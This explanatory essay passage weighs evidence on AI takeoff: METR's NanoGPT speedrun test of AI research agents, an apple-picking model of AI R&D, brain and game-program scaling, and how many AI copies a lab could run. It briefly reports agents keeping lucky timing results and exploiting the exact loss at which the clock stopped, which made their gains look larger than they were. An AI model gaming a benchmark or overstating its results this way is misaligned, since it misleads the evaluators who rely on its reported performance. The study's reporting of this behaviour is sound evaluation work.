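Ord warned against relying on the finding that some agents cost as much as people, because he was puzzled by how expensive the OpenAI models looked. METR's prices for them appeared to be estimates based on o1, and a similar chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between them and other companies' models. The figures also cover only models released by 2025. If prices fell at Epoch AI's rate, then a year later the work o3 did for $350 an hour would cost $35 to $70 an hour, well below the engineer's wage.

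Lower prices let an agent get the same results for less money, but they don't raise the best result it can reach. If its curve flattens at two hours, a cheaper version still flattens at two hours, only on a smaller budget. The comparison with people therefore depends on whether agents keep making progress as their budgets grow.

METR saw the same pattern in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024. Agents did better than human experts on small budgets and worse on large ones. *EdgeBench* (2026) cites a long programming contest in which agents similarly levelled off while strong human competitors kept improving.

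### A contest in making AI training faster

In *Expenditure Horizon* (July 2026), METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the two curves cross, where the agent achieves as much as people given the same money. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. If agents did better at every budget, the curves would never cross and the measure would stop working. METR notes that many definitions would count such a result across AI research as full automation of that research.

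METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The chips and the target loss are fixed, but contestants may change almost everything else. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest is a small-scale version of real AI research, and one method invented for it, the Muon optimiser, is now widely used in much larger models.

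METR first estimated what an improvement costs when people make it. It asked two leading contestants about six of their records. These had taken about 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, which is about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates were too low for the six records, so METR scaled all its estimates up, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 for each 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

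METR's figure is probably an underestimate. It leaves out about 500 hours that one of the two contestants spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas, or about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records. It also leaves out the work behind published research that the contestants borrowed.

The cost of a 1% gain also barely changed as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, this corresponds to an idea-difficulty exponent close to zero, meaning improvements did not get noticeably harder to find while efficiency doubled. METR found this surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range. One contestant told METR that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". This is some evidence against the view that research can't speed up without more chips, at least for models this small.

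METR started the agents from record 78, set in March 2026, when training took 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 high-end chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own tokens and on experiments. METR tested six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their solutions, because training times vary by chance and the agents had kept the lucky results. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. At METR's rate, people given $10,000 would have achieved 4%.

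The exact horizons depend heavily on the estimate for people:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The middle row is METR's main result, and the two comparisons in the sceptical argument look very different there. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours, so Opus 4.8 did about as much as one skilled contestant would in half a working week. The agents' contribution was very small compared with the work of all the contestants together, which METR estimates at about 1,650 hours, worth roughly $250,000.

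The improvements also varied in quality. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how training data reaches the chips, which it found by timing each training step. But most of the agents' work was "fiddling with knobs", and less useful for other models than people's contributions. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, largely by varying the same few settings. Some changes worked only because they exploited the exact loss at which the clock stopped.

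Some features of the test made the agents look worse than they are. Record 78 already included improvements by other AI systems, so some of the easy gains were gone. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks better software around the agents would reduce this, though it doesn't expect the horizons to change dramatically. METR also tested agents working alone, and people with AI assistance may do better than either people or agents alone.

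Other features of the test could also make the models look better than they are. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they train their models on this contest. METR had earlier tried starting from a much older record, but left out those results after finding that the models had memorized later records. It found no sign that they had memorized records after number 78.

METR also left out the newest models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* lists Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 as missing, and more models have been released since. The article also reports that Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and needs 26% fewer steps for similar results. If METR is right about costs, such savings would matter less than the ability to find new kinds of improvement.

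### Low apples and high apples

If an agent can do $3,000 worth of human work for $3,000, it isn't obvious why running it a hundred times wouldn't produce $300,000 worth. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer an explanation by comparing research to picking apples from a tree. A robot picks faster than a person but reaches only the lower branches. Once it has cleared them, a second robot with the same reach has almost nothing left to pick.

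In the model, each possible improvement is an apple, and its height is its difficulty for the agent. Let s be the share of apples within the agent's reach, x the money spent on people and y the money spent on agents. If people find apples at rate p and agents at rate q, the share still on the tree is:

s e<sup>−px − qy</sup> + (1 − s) e<sup>−px</sup>

Spending on agents shrinks only the first term. The second term, the apples on the high branches, stays the same however large y becomes.

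Suppose there are 100 possible improvements and the agent can find only the 40 easiest. For every $1,000 spent on it, the agent finds 90% of the remaining improvements within its reach, while people find 10% of all remaining improvements, easy or hard, for the same amount.

| Budget | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 36 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 39.6 | 19 |
| $5,000 | 40 | 41 |
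| $10,000 | 40 | 65 |
| $20,000 | 40 | 88 |

At $1,000, the agent is more than three times as productive as people. Its expenditure horizon is just under $5,000, where the two columns meet. If a second copy starts after the first has spent $2,000, it has less than half an improvement left to find. A million copies would still find no more than 40 improvements.

The best plan in this example is to spend about $1,100 on the agent and everything after that on people. The agent's work puts the project ahead, but from then on people make the same percentage progress per dollar as they would have without it. Each new generation of models brings a one-time jump. If a new model can reach 60 improvements instead of 40, it quickly finds any of the 20 additional improvements that people haven't already found, and then it runs out too.

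The growth models discussed earlier treat technology as a single quantity, which a million copies of an AI researcher could raise greatly. Cunningham and Shetty instead separate the improvements the agent can make from those it can't. If they are right, AI could be far more productive than any one person on a small budget and still add little to a large research community, however many copies its owners ran.

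A fast takeoff remains possible in their model, because improvements to AI can extend the reach of the next generation, which then finds more improvements. This continues without human help if each doubling of an agent's time horizon lets it improve its successor by more than one doubling. If many improvements lie just above the current limit, each jump leads to a larger one. If there are few, the jumps shrink until people find something new.

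Cunningham and Shetty give examples from early 2026 that fit the pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for two days on training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which cut the training time by around 11%. Karpathy found the changes real but not novel. The mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had helped solve about fifty of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, that some six hundred remained, and that he expected the next big advance in the models to solve a few more. Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents at the time could advance a well-studied problem by as much as a professional would in about a week, though elsewhere they say a month.

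The model leaves out a lot. A human discovery can open up new easy improvements for agents, such as when a new training method comes with settings to tune. People also use AI in their own research, which could help them find the harder improvements faster too. The limit on what an agent can find is probably less sharp than in the model. In METR's contest, each doubling of the budget improved the better agents' results by a roughly constant amount until spending was in the thousands of dollars, after which the gains became small.

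### The model and the latest systems

METR's contest provides a partial test, since all six models started from the same record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no real improvements, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found improvements of 1% to 1.5%. The new generation of models made progress where spending more on the older ones had not helped. AISI's results on reach suggest the same, as does a result in mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, a much harder problem than the easier ones Tao had described.

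The model also predicts that each jump soon runs out, which is harder to check from outside an AI company. The closest available check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Mowshowitz summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). According to that summary, AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

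The two studies measured different things, so this finding doesn't necessarily conflict with how little the agents added in the speedrun. Anthropic's researchers work alongside the AI and use newer models. Cunningham and Shetty also expected agents to do worse on pretraining than on parts of AI research where changes take few resources to test, such as the software around a model.

A doubled pace doesn't refute the apple-picking model either. Cunningham and Shetty expected overall progress to look smooth, because companies release new models so often that the jumps blend together. Distinguishing a lasting acceleration from a series of jumps would require data on researchers who keep using the same model for a long time. Anthropic may have such data, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

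Later in November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested the newest public models on abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, on a set of tasks that now includes much longer ones. The models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

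These weaknesses suggest which work is currently too hard for AI agents. An agent that can't tell a useful test from a useless one gains little from designing a thousand of them, and extra copies of the agent would have the same weakness. But people have to do this work only until some generation of models can do it, and each generation so far has extended what models can do.

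## Evidence from brains and game-playing programs

Brains and game-playing programs offer separate evidence on how ability changes with size and computation. Evolution has produced brains of many sizes, and one large-brained species, humans, does science. Game-playing programs are much narrower, but researchers can rate them on the same scale as people. In chess and Go, programs have gone from losing to amateurs to beating every human player.

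### Neuron counts

A large brain doesn't necessarily have many neurons, because neuron density differs between groups of animals. Researchers estimate the number of neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a soup and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. The table combines figures from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, *The elephant brain in numbers* and *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*.

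| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain (billions) | Neurons in the cerebral cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 | 16 |
| Gorilla | 33 | 9 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 | 8 |
| African elephant | 251 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | – | 3.2 |
| Macaques and baboons | – | 1–3 |

The cortex, the outer part of the brain, handles much of perception, planning and language. The elephant has more neurons than a person, but 97% of them are in the cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the brain. The whale's cortex weighs about twice as much as a human's but has a fifth of the neurons.

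The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues argue in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) that the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains, and that it is remarkable for its number of neurons rather than their distribution.

### From chimpanzee to human

People have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and about twice as many in the cortex, yet they can do things far beyond chimpanzees, such as landing on the Moon. If the extra neurons explain the difference, then fewer than two doublings in neuron count brought an enormous gain in ability. In a language model, by contrast, tripling the parameters would lower the loss by only about 8% under Kaplan's scaling law.

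But brains changed in more than size, and Yudkowsky thinks better algorithms account for most of the difference between apes and humans. He argues that if enlarging an ape-like brain had been enough to produce a human one, evolution would have done so much sooner, because organ size can change quickly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the returns to size alone. It does count against the idea that every modest gain in intelligence needs many times more hardware, since a threefold increase, together with the new algorithms, was enough to produce a human brain.

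A different reply is that culture explains most of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved. People pass on what they learn through speech and writing, and there are far more people than chimpanzees. On this view, the Moon landing is evidence about humanity as a whole more than about a single brain. The ability to accumulate knowledge may also be a threshold that a species crosses only once, in which case an even larger brain would not bring another gain of the same kind.

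Yudkowsky answers that culture depends on individual intelligence. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. He also suspects that people are only just past the threshold, because they cannot copy skills between brains as AI systems could. But he concedes that going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter more than going from a little to perfect sharing. With only one such transition to study, nobody can say how much of the gap is due to size, algorithms or culture.

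### Returns during human evolution

The earliest members of the human lineage had brains of about 350 ml. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the average reached 1,499 ml about seven million years later, in the late Stone Age. Most of the growth came in the last three million years, starting from about 450 ml in *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor that walked upright.

Yudkowsky sees no sign of diminishing returns in this record. By his figures, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from there to modern humans. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer. One objection is that these are only three named points, and nobody knows how much intelligence lies between them. Yudkowsky answers that brain size grew at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. Püschel,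 Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, also found faster growth in more recent lineages.

However, brain size is an imperfect measure of intelligence. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* points out that *Homo floresiensis*, a species that lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml.

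Yudkowsky's argument from energy avoids this problem. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, or extra neurons added little thinking, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that saved the energy. But brains grew about fourfold, so the benefit of more brain tissue must have kept outweighing the extra energy it used.

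Yudkowsky thinks the mathematics of natural selection makes it unlikely that returns fell and stronger selection for intelligence made up for it. A mutation that increases an animal's reproductive success by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole species, which takes roughly 875 generations in a population of 500,000. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance would be 0.6% and the time about 8,750 generations. If the benefit of each improvement had shrunk that much, brains would hardly have evolved.

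These arguments concern how much intelligence increased the number of offspring, which may differ from how much it improved problem-solving. If people compete mainly with one another, being slightly cleverer than a rival could bring a large reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky accepts that this could have happened if people preferred the cleverest mates. The fossil record also ends at the human level, so it can't show whether intelligence becomes much harder to improve beyond that. He thinks it unlikely that the difficulty would rise sharply at exactly that point.

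### Why brains stopped growing

Human brains have shrunk somewhat since the late Stone Age, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today. A sceptic could argue that evolution enlarged the brain until more neurons were no longer worthwhile, which would put people near the point where returns fall.

However, evolution would also stop there if larger brains had serious drawbacks. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* argues that every neuron needs about the same amount of energy, so a brain with twice as many neurons needs about twice as much energy. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that this limited the brain size of the other great apes and that human ancestors found a way around it. One proposed explanation is cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available, but *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control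 and Cooking* rejects it and finds little consensus on why brains grew. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal.

An AI developer faces neither limit. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but a company that wants a larger model can buy more chips and electricity for as long as it can afford them.

Yudkowsky doubts that the difficulty of birth fully explains why human brains stopped growing, since people with larger than average heads are born safely. He infers that recent evolution has not strongly selected for larger brains. But that may only mean that greater intelligence stopped leading to more children, and he points out that John von Neumann had just one child.

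### People with similar brains

Among people, brain volume has a weak positive correlation with intelligence-test scores. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and estimated the correlation at 0.24. Reasonable ways of selecting and analysing the studies gave estimates from 0.10 to 0.37, and selective reporting had probably inflated the results somewhat.

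A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is larger than 84% of other people's would score, on average, 3.6 IQ points above the mean. Some of this small difference may be due to other causes, such as childhood nutrition.

The blog post *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) asks how people with such similar brains can differ so much in ability. If brains obeyed scaling laws like those of language models, a noticeable gain in ability would take several times as many neurons. Human brains vary in volume by less than a factor of two, yet some people make major discoveries while others struggle with simple intellectual tasks.

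The post considers several explanations. A tiny difference in underlying error might greatly change which problems a person can solve, as Magic's mathematics results suggest for language models. Alternatively, the differences between people may be small on any objective scale, and look large because intelligence tests leave out the tasks that nearly everyone or nobody can do. People's brains might also be wired differently, so that some gain more from each additional neuron.

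Another possible explanation is that harmful mutations add noise to the signals between neurons, which would disrupt long chains of reasoning more than quick recognition. If so, a brain without such mutations could be far more capable than any real person's brain of the same size. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* favours a combination of mutations and the large effects of small errors.

One commenter argued that people's interests shape what they practise, so they effectively train on different data. Another compared human brains to models trained on faulty chips, each of which makes different arithmetic mistakes. Averaging over a species cancels out such faults, which may be why brain size seems to matter more between species than between people.

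People's neuron counts may differ more than their brain volumes. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies in which cortical neuron counts varied between people by 100% or more. One found a range from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, and its lowest count was below the estimate for chimpanzees. Counting methods differ and some of this spread may be measurement error, but the overlap suggests that neuron count alone doesn't separate people from chimpanzees. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* states that its author knows of no study that has tested whether people with higher intelligence test scores have more neurons.

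If mutations or wiring explain most of the differences, the human level is not the best that a network the size of a human brain can do. An AI could then exceed that level through better design, without being larger.

### What a rating difference means

Game programs are easier to study than brains because developers can change the amount of compute and measure the result in Elo points. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected score is:

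E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. The expected score rises to 64% for a player rated 100 points above the opponent, 76% for 200 points, and 91% for 400. Only the difference matters, so adding the same number to every rating doesn't change the expected scores. The system assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. That is false for some games, such as rock-paper-scissors.

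### Compute in chess and Go

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. Each extra move it looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it has to check. If each player had ten possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead would mean checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean checking a million.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 points in chess (about 73 points per doubling) and 246 points in Go. They say that linear improvements in performance require exponential increases in compute.

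A program that gains a steady 73 points per doubling of compute can go from regularly losing to a human champion to winning almost every game. The table shows how such a program would score against the champion. At a relative compute of 1, the two are equally strong.

| Relative compute | Rating difference | Expected score against the champion |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | −364 | 11% |
| 1/8 | −219 | 22% |
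| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | +219 | 78% |
| 32 | +364 | 89% |
| 1,024 | +728 | 98.5% |

Each doubling of compute adds no more to the program's rating than the last, but the champion's rating is fixed. Ten doublings take the program from scoring 11% against the champion to scoring 89%. Chess programs improved by an average of 37.6 rating points a year, so that improvement would have taken them about 19 years. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate it does for AI in general, ten doublings would take three years.

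In 2021 the best chess program, Stockfish 13, was rated 3,547. The highest rating any person had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The 665-point difference implies an expected score of 98% for the program, but the comparison with people is less certain because strong programs now play mainly against one another.

Some of the improvement credited to compute came from better software. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with the later program Deep Rybka 3. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3,202 and ran at 2.4 billion operations per second. By Thompson and colleagues' estimate, having a fifth of the compute should have lowered its rating by about 170 points, so better software added roughly 670 points, as much as a nearly 600-fold increase in compute would. The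 comparison is rough because Deep Blue also relied on 480 specialised chess processors.

Thompson and colleagues nevertheless find that compute explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings. But later programs had both faster computers and better software, so a fit that includes only compute will count some of the gains from software as gains from compute. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers have shown by experiment that more compute improves performance. Those experiments show that compute helps, but not that it accounts for 88% of the progress. The Deep Blue team expected a slightly smaller gain from faster hardware, about 200 rating points for a tenfold increase in speed. In Go, compute explains only 49% of the variation.

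Ten times more compute multiplies a chess program's odds of winning by about four. Returns still diminish by this measure, but much less sharply than they do in Elo points.

### Training and search in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) avoided the problem of changing software by using one method, AlphaZero, throughout. AlphaZero trains a neural network through games against itself and searches possible moves to improve on the network's first choice. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

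Until they approached perfect play, the best programs gained about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, twice as much as in chess. Jones calculates that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. Ten times the compute multiplies a program's odds of winning by about 18, so returns increase when strength is measured in odds.

Each network improved and then levelled off. But larger networks could reach higher ratings, so the best achievable result kept rising with compute until it reached perfect play. A developer who trained only one size of network could easily have mistaken that network's limit for the limit of the method.

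In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. They note that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other games, improved very little late in training. If the same law applied to those games, networks up to 100 times larger could have become stronger in the same training time. Neumann and Gros caution that it might not, because chess and Go are much larger games with different rules.

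Jones also varied how much the programs searched before each move. With ten times more training, a program could search about 15 times less and play equally well, so extra training is worthwhile for a program that will play many games. More search also made a given network stronger, but only up to a point, like the AI agents that stop making progress on larger budgets.

Board size determined how far a program could improve. Each step up in size, such as from 8×8 to 9×9, added about 500 points to the gap between random and perfect play. It also multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board took about 118,000 times as much compute as a 3×3 board.

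### From games to general AI

In chess, the same straight-line trend runs from programs far below the human champion to programs far above, with no sign of a barrier at the human level. This is good evidence against the second step of the sceptical argument, that diminishing returns would keep AI at or below the level of one person. How far AI can surpass people depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, a careful adult already plays perfectly, so no program can do better. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,135 was more than 1,300 points above that of the best human player. Nobody knows how far AI could surpass people at AI research.

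The rate of improvement in games is less likely to carry over to language models. A game has fixed rules and a clear result, and a program can practise against itself as often as its developers can afford. Language models start by learning from human writing, and much of the work they still do badly has no clear result.

A player can also win nearly every game while being only slightly better in absolute terms. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times more compute reduces the error in three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error fell from 5.8 degrees to 3.0, while the US weather service's computing power grew enormously. A forecaster with twice a rival's compute might be more accurate year after year, but only by about a tenth of a degree.

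AI research resembles forecasting in this respect. An AI could outperform every human researcher while making discoveries that improve the next system only slightly more than theirs do, and a takeoff depends on the size of those improvements.

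## The comparison with humanity as a whole

Chess ratings and neuron counts are used to compare AI with individual people, but no individual could build a passenger jet. That takes thousands of specialists using tools and knowledge inherited from earlier generations. If ability lies mostly in culture, specialisation and institutions, an AI as able as one person is only one more worker among billions. The third step of the sceptical argument depends on this comparison between AI and humanity as a whole.

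### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue in *Innovation in the collective brain* that how fast a society invents depends less on rare geniuses than on how well its members learn from one another. They describe societies as collective brains, in which people copy, combine and improve ideas, often without knowing why they work. At least 22 inventors had worked on incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection separately, had read some of the same books. Explorers, despite having the same large brains as everyone else, have repeatedly failed to survive where they lacked local know-how.

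Numbers matter because learning is imperfect. In Muthukrishna and Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation copies the most skilled person in the old one. Most learners do worse than that person, but results vary, and in a large group somebody is likely to do better. Let z be the expert's skill, g the gap between the expert and the average learner, and w the width of the spread among learners. For the distribution in the model (a Gumbel distribution), the best of N learners reaches, on average:

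z − g + w ln(N)

The skill improves only if w ln(N) is larger than g. This requires about 150 learners if g is five times w, and about 1,100 if g is seven times w. A smaller group gradually loses the skill, even if its members are as clever as their ancestors. Returns to group size diminish, since each doubling adds the same 0.69w, but the benefit recurs in every generation.

Pacific islands with larger populations and more contact with other islands tended to have more numerous and more complex tools. This is only a correlation, but experiments suggest a similar effect. In Derex and Boyd's (2015) *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, people designed virtual objects on a computer, and groups produced more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. The participants' own reasoning also mattered a great deal, so the experiment doesn't support the view that individual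 ability is unimportant.

Institutions add to what groups can do. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What makes us smart* that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds".

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, used similar reasoning in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. A clever person raised in the jungle, he wrote, "is but a hairless ape". He expected that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would achieve no more than a clever person does today. He argued that no individual has designed a mind better than a human one, and that civilisation may eventually do so, but only through the work of countless people with books, computers and mathematics. Chollet concluded that a single AI would be no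 more able than a single person to build a mind better than its own, and that it would contribute to civilisation's steady progress without changing the pace much.

Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). His main counterexample is Go. Generations of players had built up a great deal of knowledge about the game, and AlphaGo Zero overtook them all after three days of playing against itself. A single system can therefore go well beyond what civilisation has achieved on a problem, so Chollet needs to explain why designing AI should be different. One plausible reason is that Go can be played entirely inside a computer, while AI research needs chips and experiments. But those bottlenecks would apply to a large research institute as much as to a lone AI.

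Yudkowsky also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people, who coordinated their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that people combine their abilities inefficiently, because speech is a slow way to connect brains. The game is weaker evidence than it seems, because choosing a chess move is one small problem that people can't usefully divide. Designing an aircraft can be divided among teams working on different parts, so a brilliant engineer working alone couldn't compete with an aircraft manufacturer.

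Chollet's other evidence was that people of extraordinary intelligence don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary things. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Yudkowsky added that none of these people had a brain 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, so their careers are weak evidence of what such a brain could do.

Another problem with the jungle comparison is that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) agree with Chollet that human intelligence is collective, but they regard the models as carriers of it. They expect AI to grow "like a city", through billions of people interacting with even more AI agents. They think the social nature of intelligence is a reason to expect rapid growth, but from a society of minds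 rather than a single one.

An AI trained on humanity's writing therefore starts with much of what separates a modern engineer from a prehistoric human, but not all of it. A chip factory depends on machines, suppliers and its workers' unwritten skills, which an AI doesn't get from reading about the factory.

### How many copies?

The most important reply to the sceptical argument is that software can be copied. A company that has trained one human-level AI already owns enough chips to run a great many copies of it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes that the first such AI takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second to run. The training compute could then run about 300 million copies for a year each (10<sup>16</sup> seconds in total). The number of copies would be more than 1,000 times the number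 of Google employees, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky's example is a hypothetical system of about 2036, with 50,000 times the training compute that Ord gives for GPT-4. A calculation closer to current practice gives a much smaller number. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, because the computer has to make a prediction and then work out how to correct every parameter. Running the model takes only the prediction, which is about 2 operations per parameter. If a company trains a model with N parameters on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), its chips perform:

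6 × N × 15 trillion ÷ 8.64 million ≈ 10.4 million × N operations a second

Dividing by 2 × N gives 5.2 million tokens a second once training is over, enough to run about 520,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, treats 500 words a second as 50 times human speed, which makes 10 tokens a second roughly the speed of human thought.

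Over 100 days, these copies would do about 143,000 years of work, compared with more than 300 million years in Karnofsky's example. He assumes far more training compute relative to the compute needed to run the model. At 10 tokens a second, his AI would have 5 trillion parameters and would have needed the equivalent of 33,000 trillion training tokens. No supply of human writing is that large, although training by trial and error could use that much compute.

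The answer also depends heavily on the other assumptions. In the table, one unit of work is what a copy running at 10 tokens a second does in the original calculation.

| Change to the calculation | Copies running at once | Units of work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 520,000 | 520,000 |
| Each copy runs at 100 tokens a second | 52,000 | 520,000 |
| The company runs a model a tenth of the size | 5.2 million | 5.2 million |
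| The company runs a model ten times the size | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Each piece of work takes ten times as many tokens | 520,000 | 52,000 |
| Ten times the size and ten times the tokens | 52,000 | 5,200 |

Speed doesn't change the total, but it matters for work that has to happen in order. Fifty-two thousand fast copies could finish a long chain of reasoning in a tenth of the time half a million slow ones would need. Model size, N, cancels out as long as the company runs the model it trained. Size does matter if the company runs a small model that imitates the large one, or needs a larger model than it could train in 100 days.

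Thinking time is the least certain of the three. The chips in the example produce about 3.15 trillion tokens a week. If an hour's skilled work takes one million tokens and a week's work takes one billion, in line with AISI's round figures, the chips could do the hour-long tasks of about 79,000 people with 40-hour weeks, but the week-long projects of only about 3,150. The same chips therefore replace 25 times fewer people when the work consists of long projects, as research usually does.

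The calculation also assumes that chips are as efficient at running models as at training them. Reading a prompt and writing an answer use the hardware differently, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models the two separately. If chips were five times less efficient at running models, the basic figure would fall to about 104,000 copies.

Published estimates are mostly higher because they include more of a company's chips than one training run uses. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compared the number of tokens GPT-5 could process in a day with the number a person processes by reading, thinking and writing. It estimated that OpenAI could deploy the equivalent of about 7 million workers, but only for tasks that AI could already do. *AI 2027* forecast that, after large gains in efficiency, a leading company could run a million copies of its AI at 50 times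 human speed on 6% of its compute.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. This would require an AI that has the skills of an expert researcher and costs about as much to run as today's systems. No one yet knows whether such an AI would cost that little.

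### Which group does AI have to outdo?

Whether half a million workers is a lot depends on the comparison. Chan and colleagues put the research staff of the leading AI companies in the thousands, and the table below uses 5,000. The world has about ten million researchers, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), and about five billion people of working age, according to Karnofsky.

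| Group | 5,200 AI workers | 520,000 AI workers | 5.2 million AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at leading AI companies (5,000) | about equal | 100 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| All researchers (10 million) | 0.05% | 5% | 52% |
| People of working age (5 billion) | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Even the largest figure is tiny compared with humanity, so the sceptical argument is right on this point. But a takeoff would start with AI research, so the relevant comparison is with the few thousand people who work on it. Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many of these researchers, which suggests that adding many more could speed it up.

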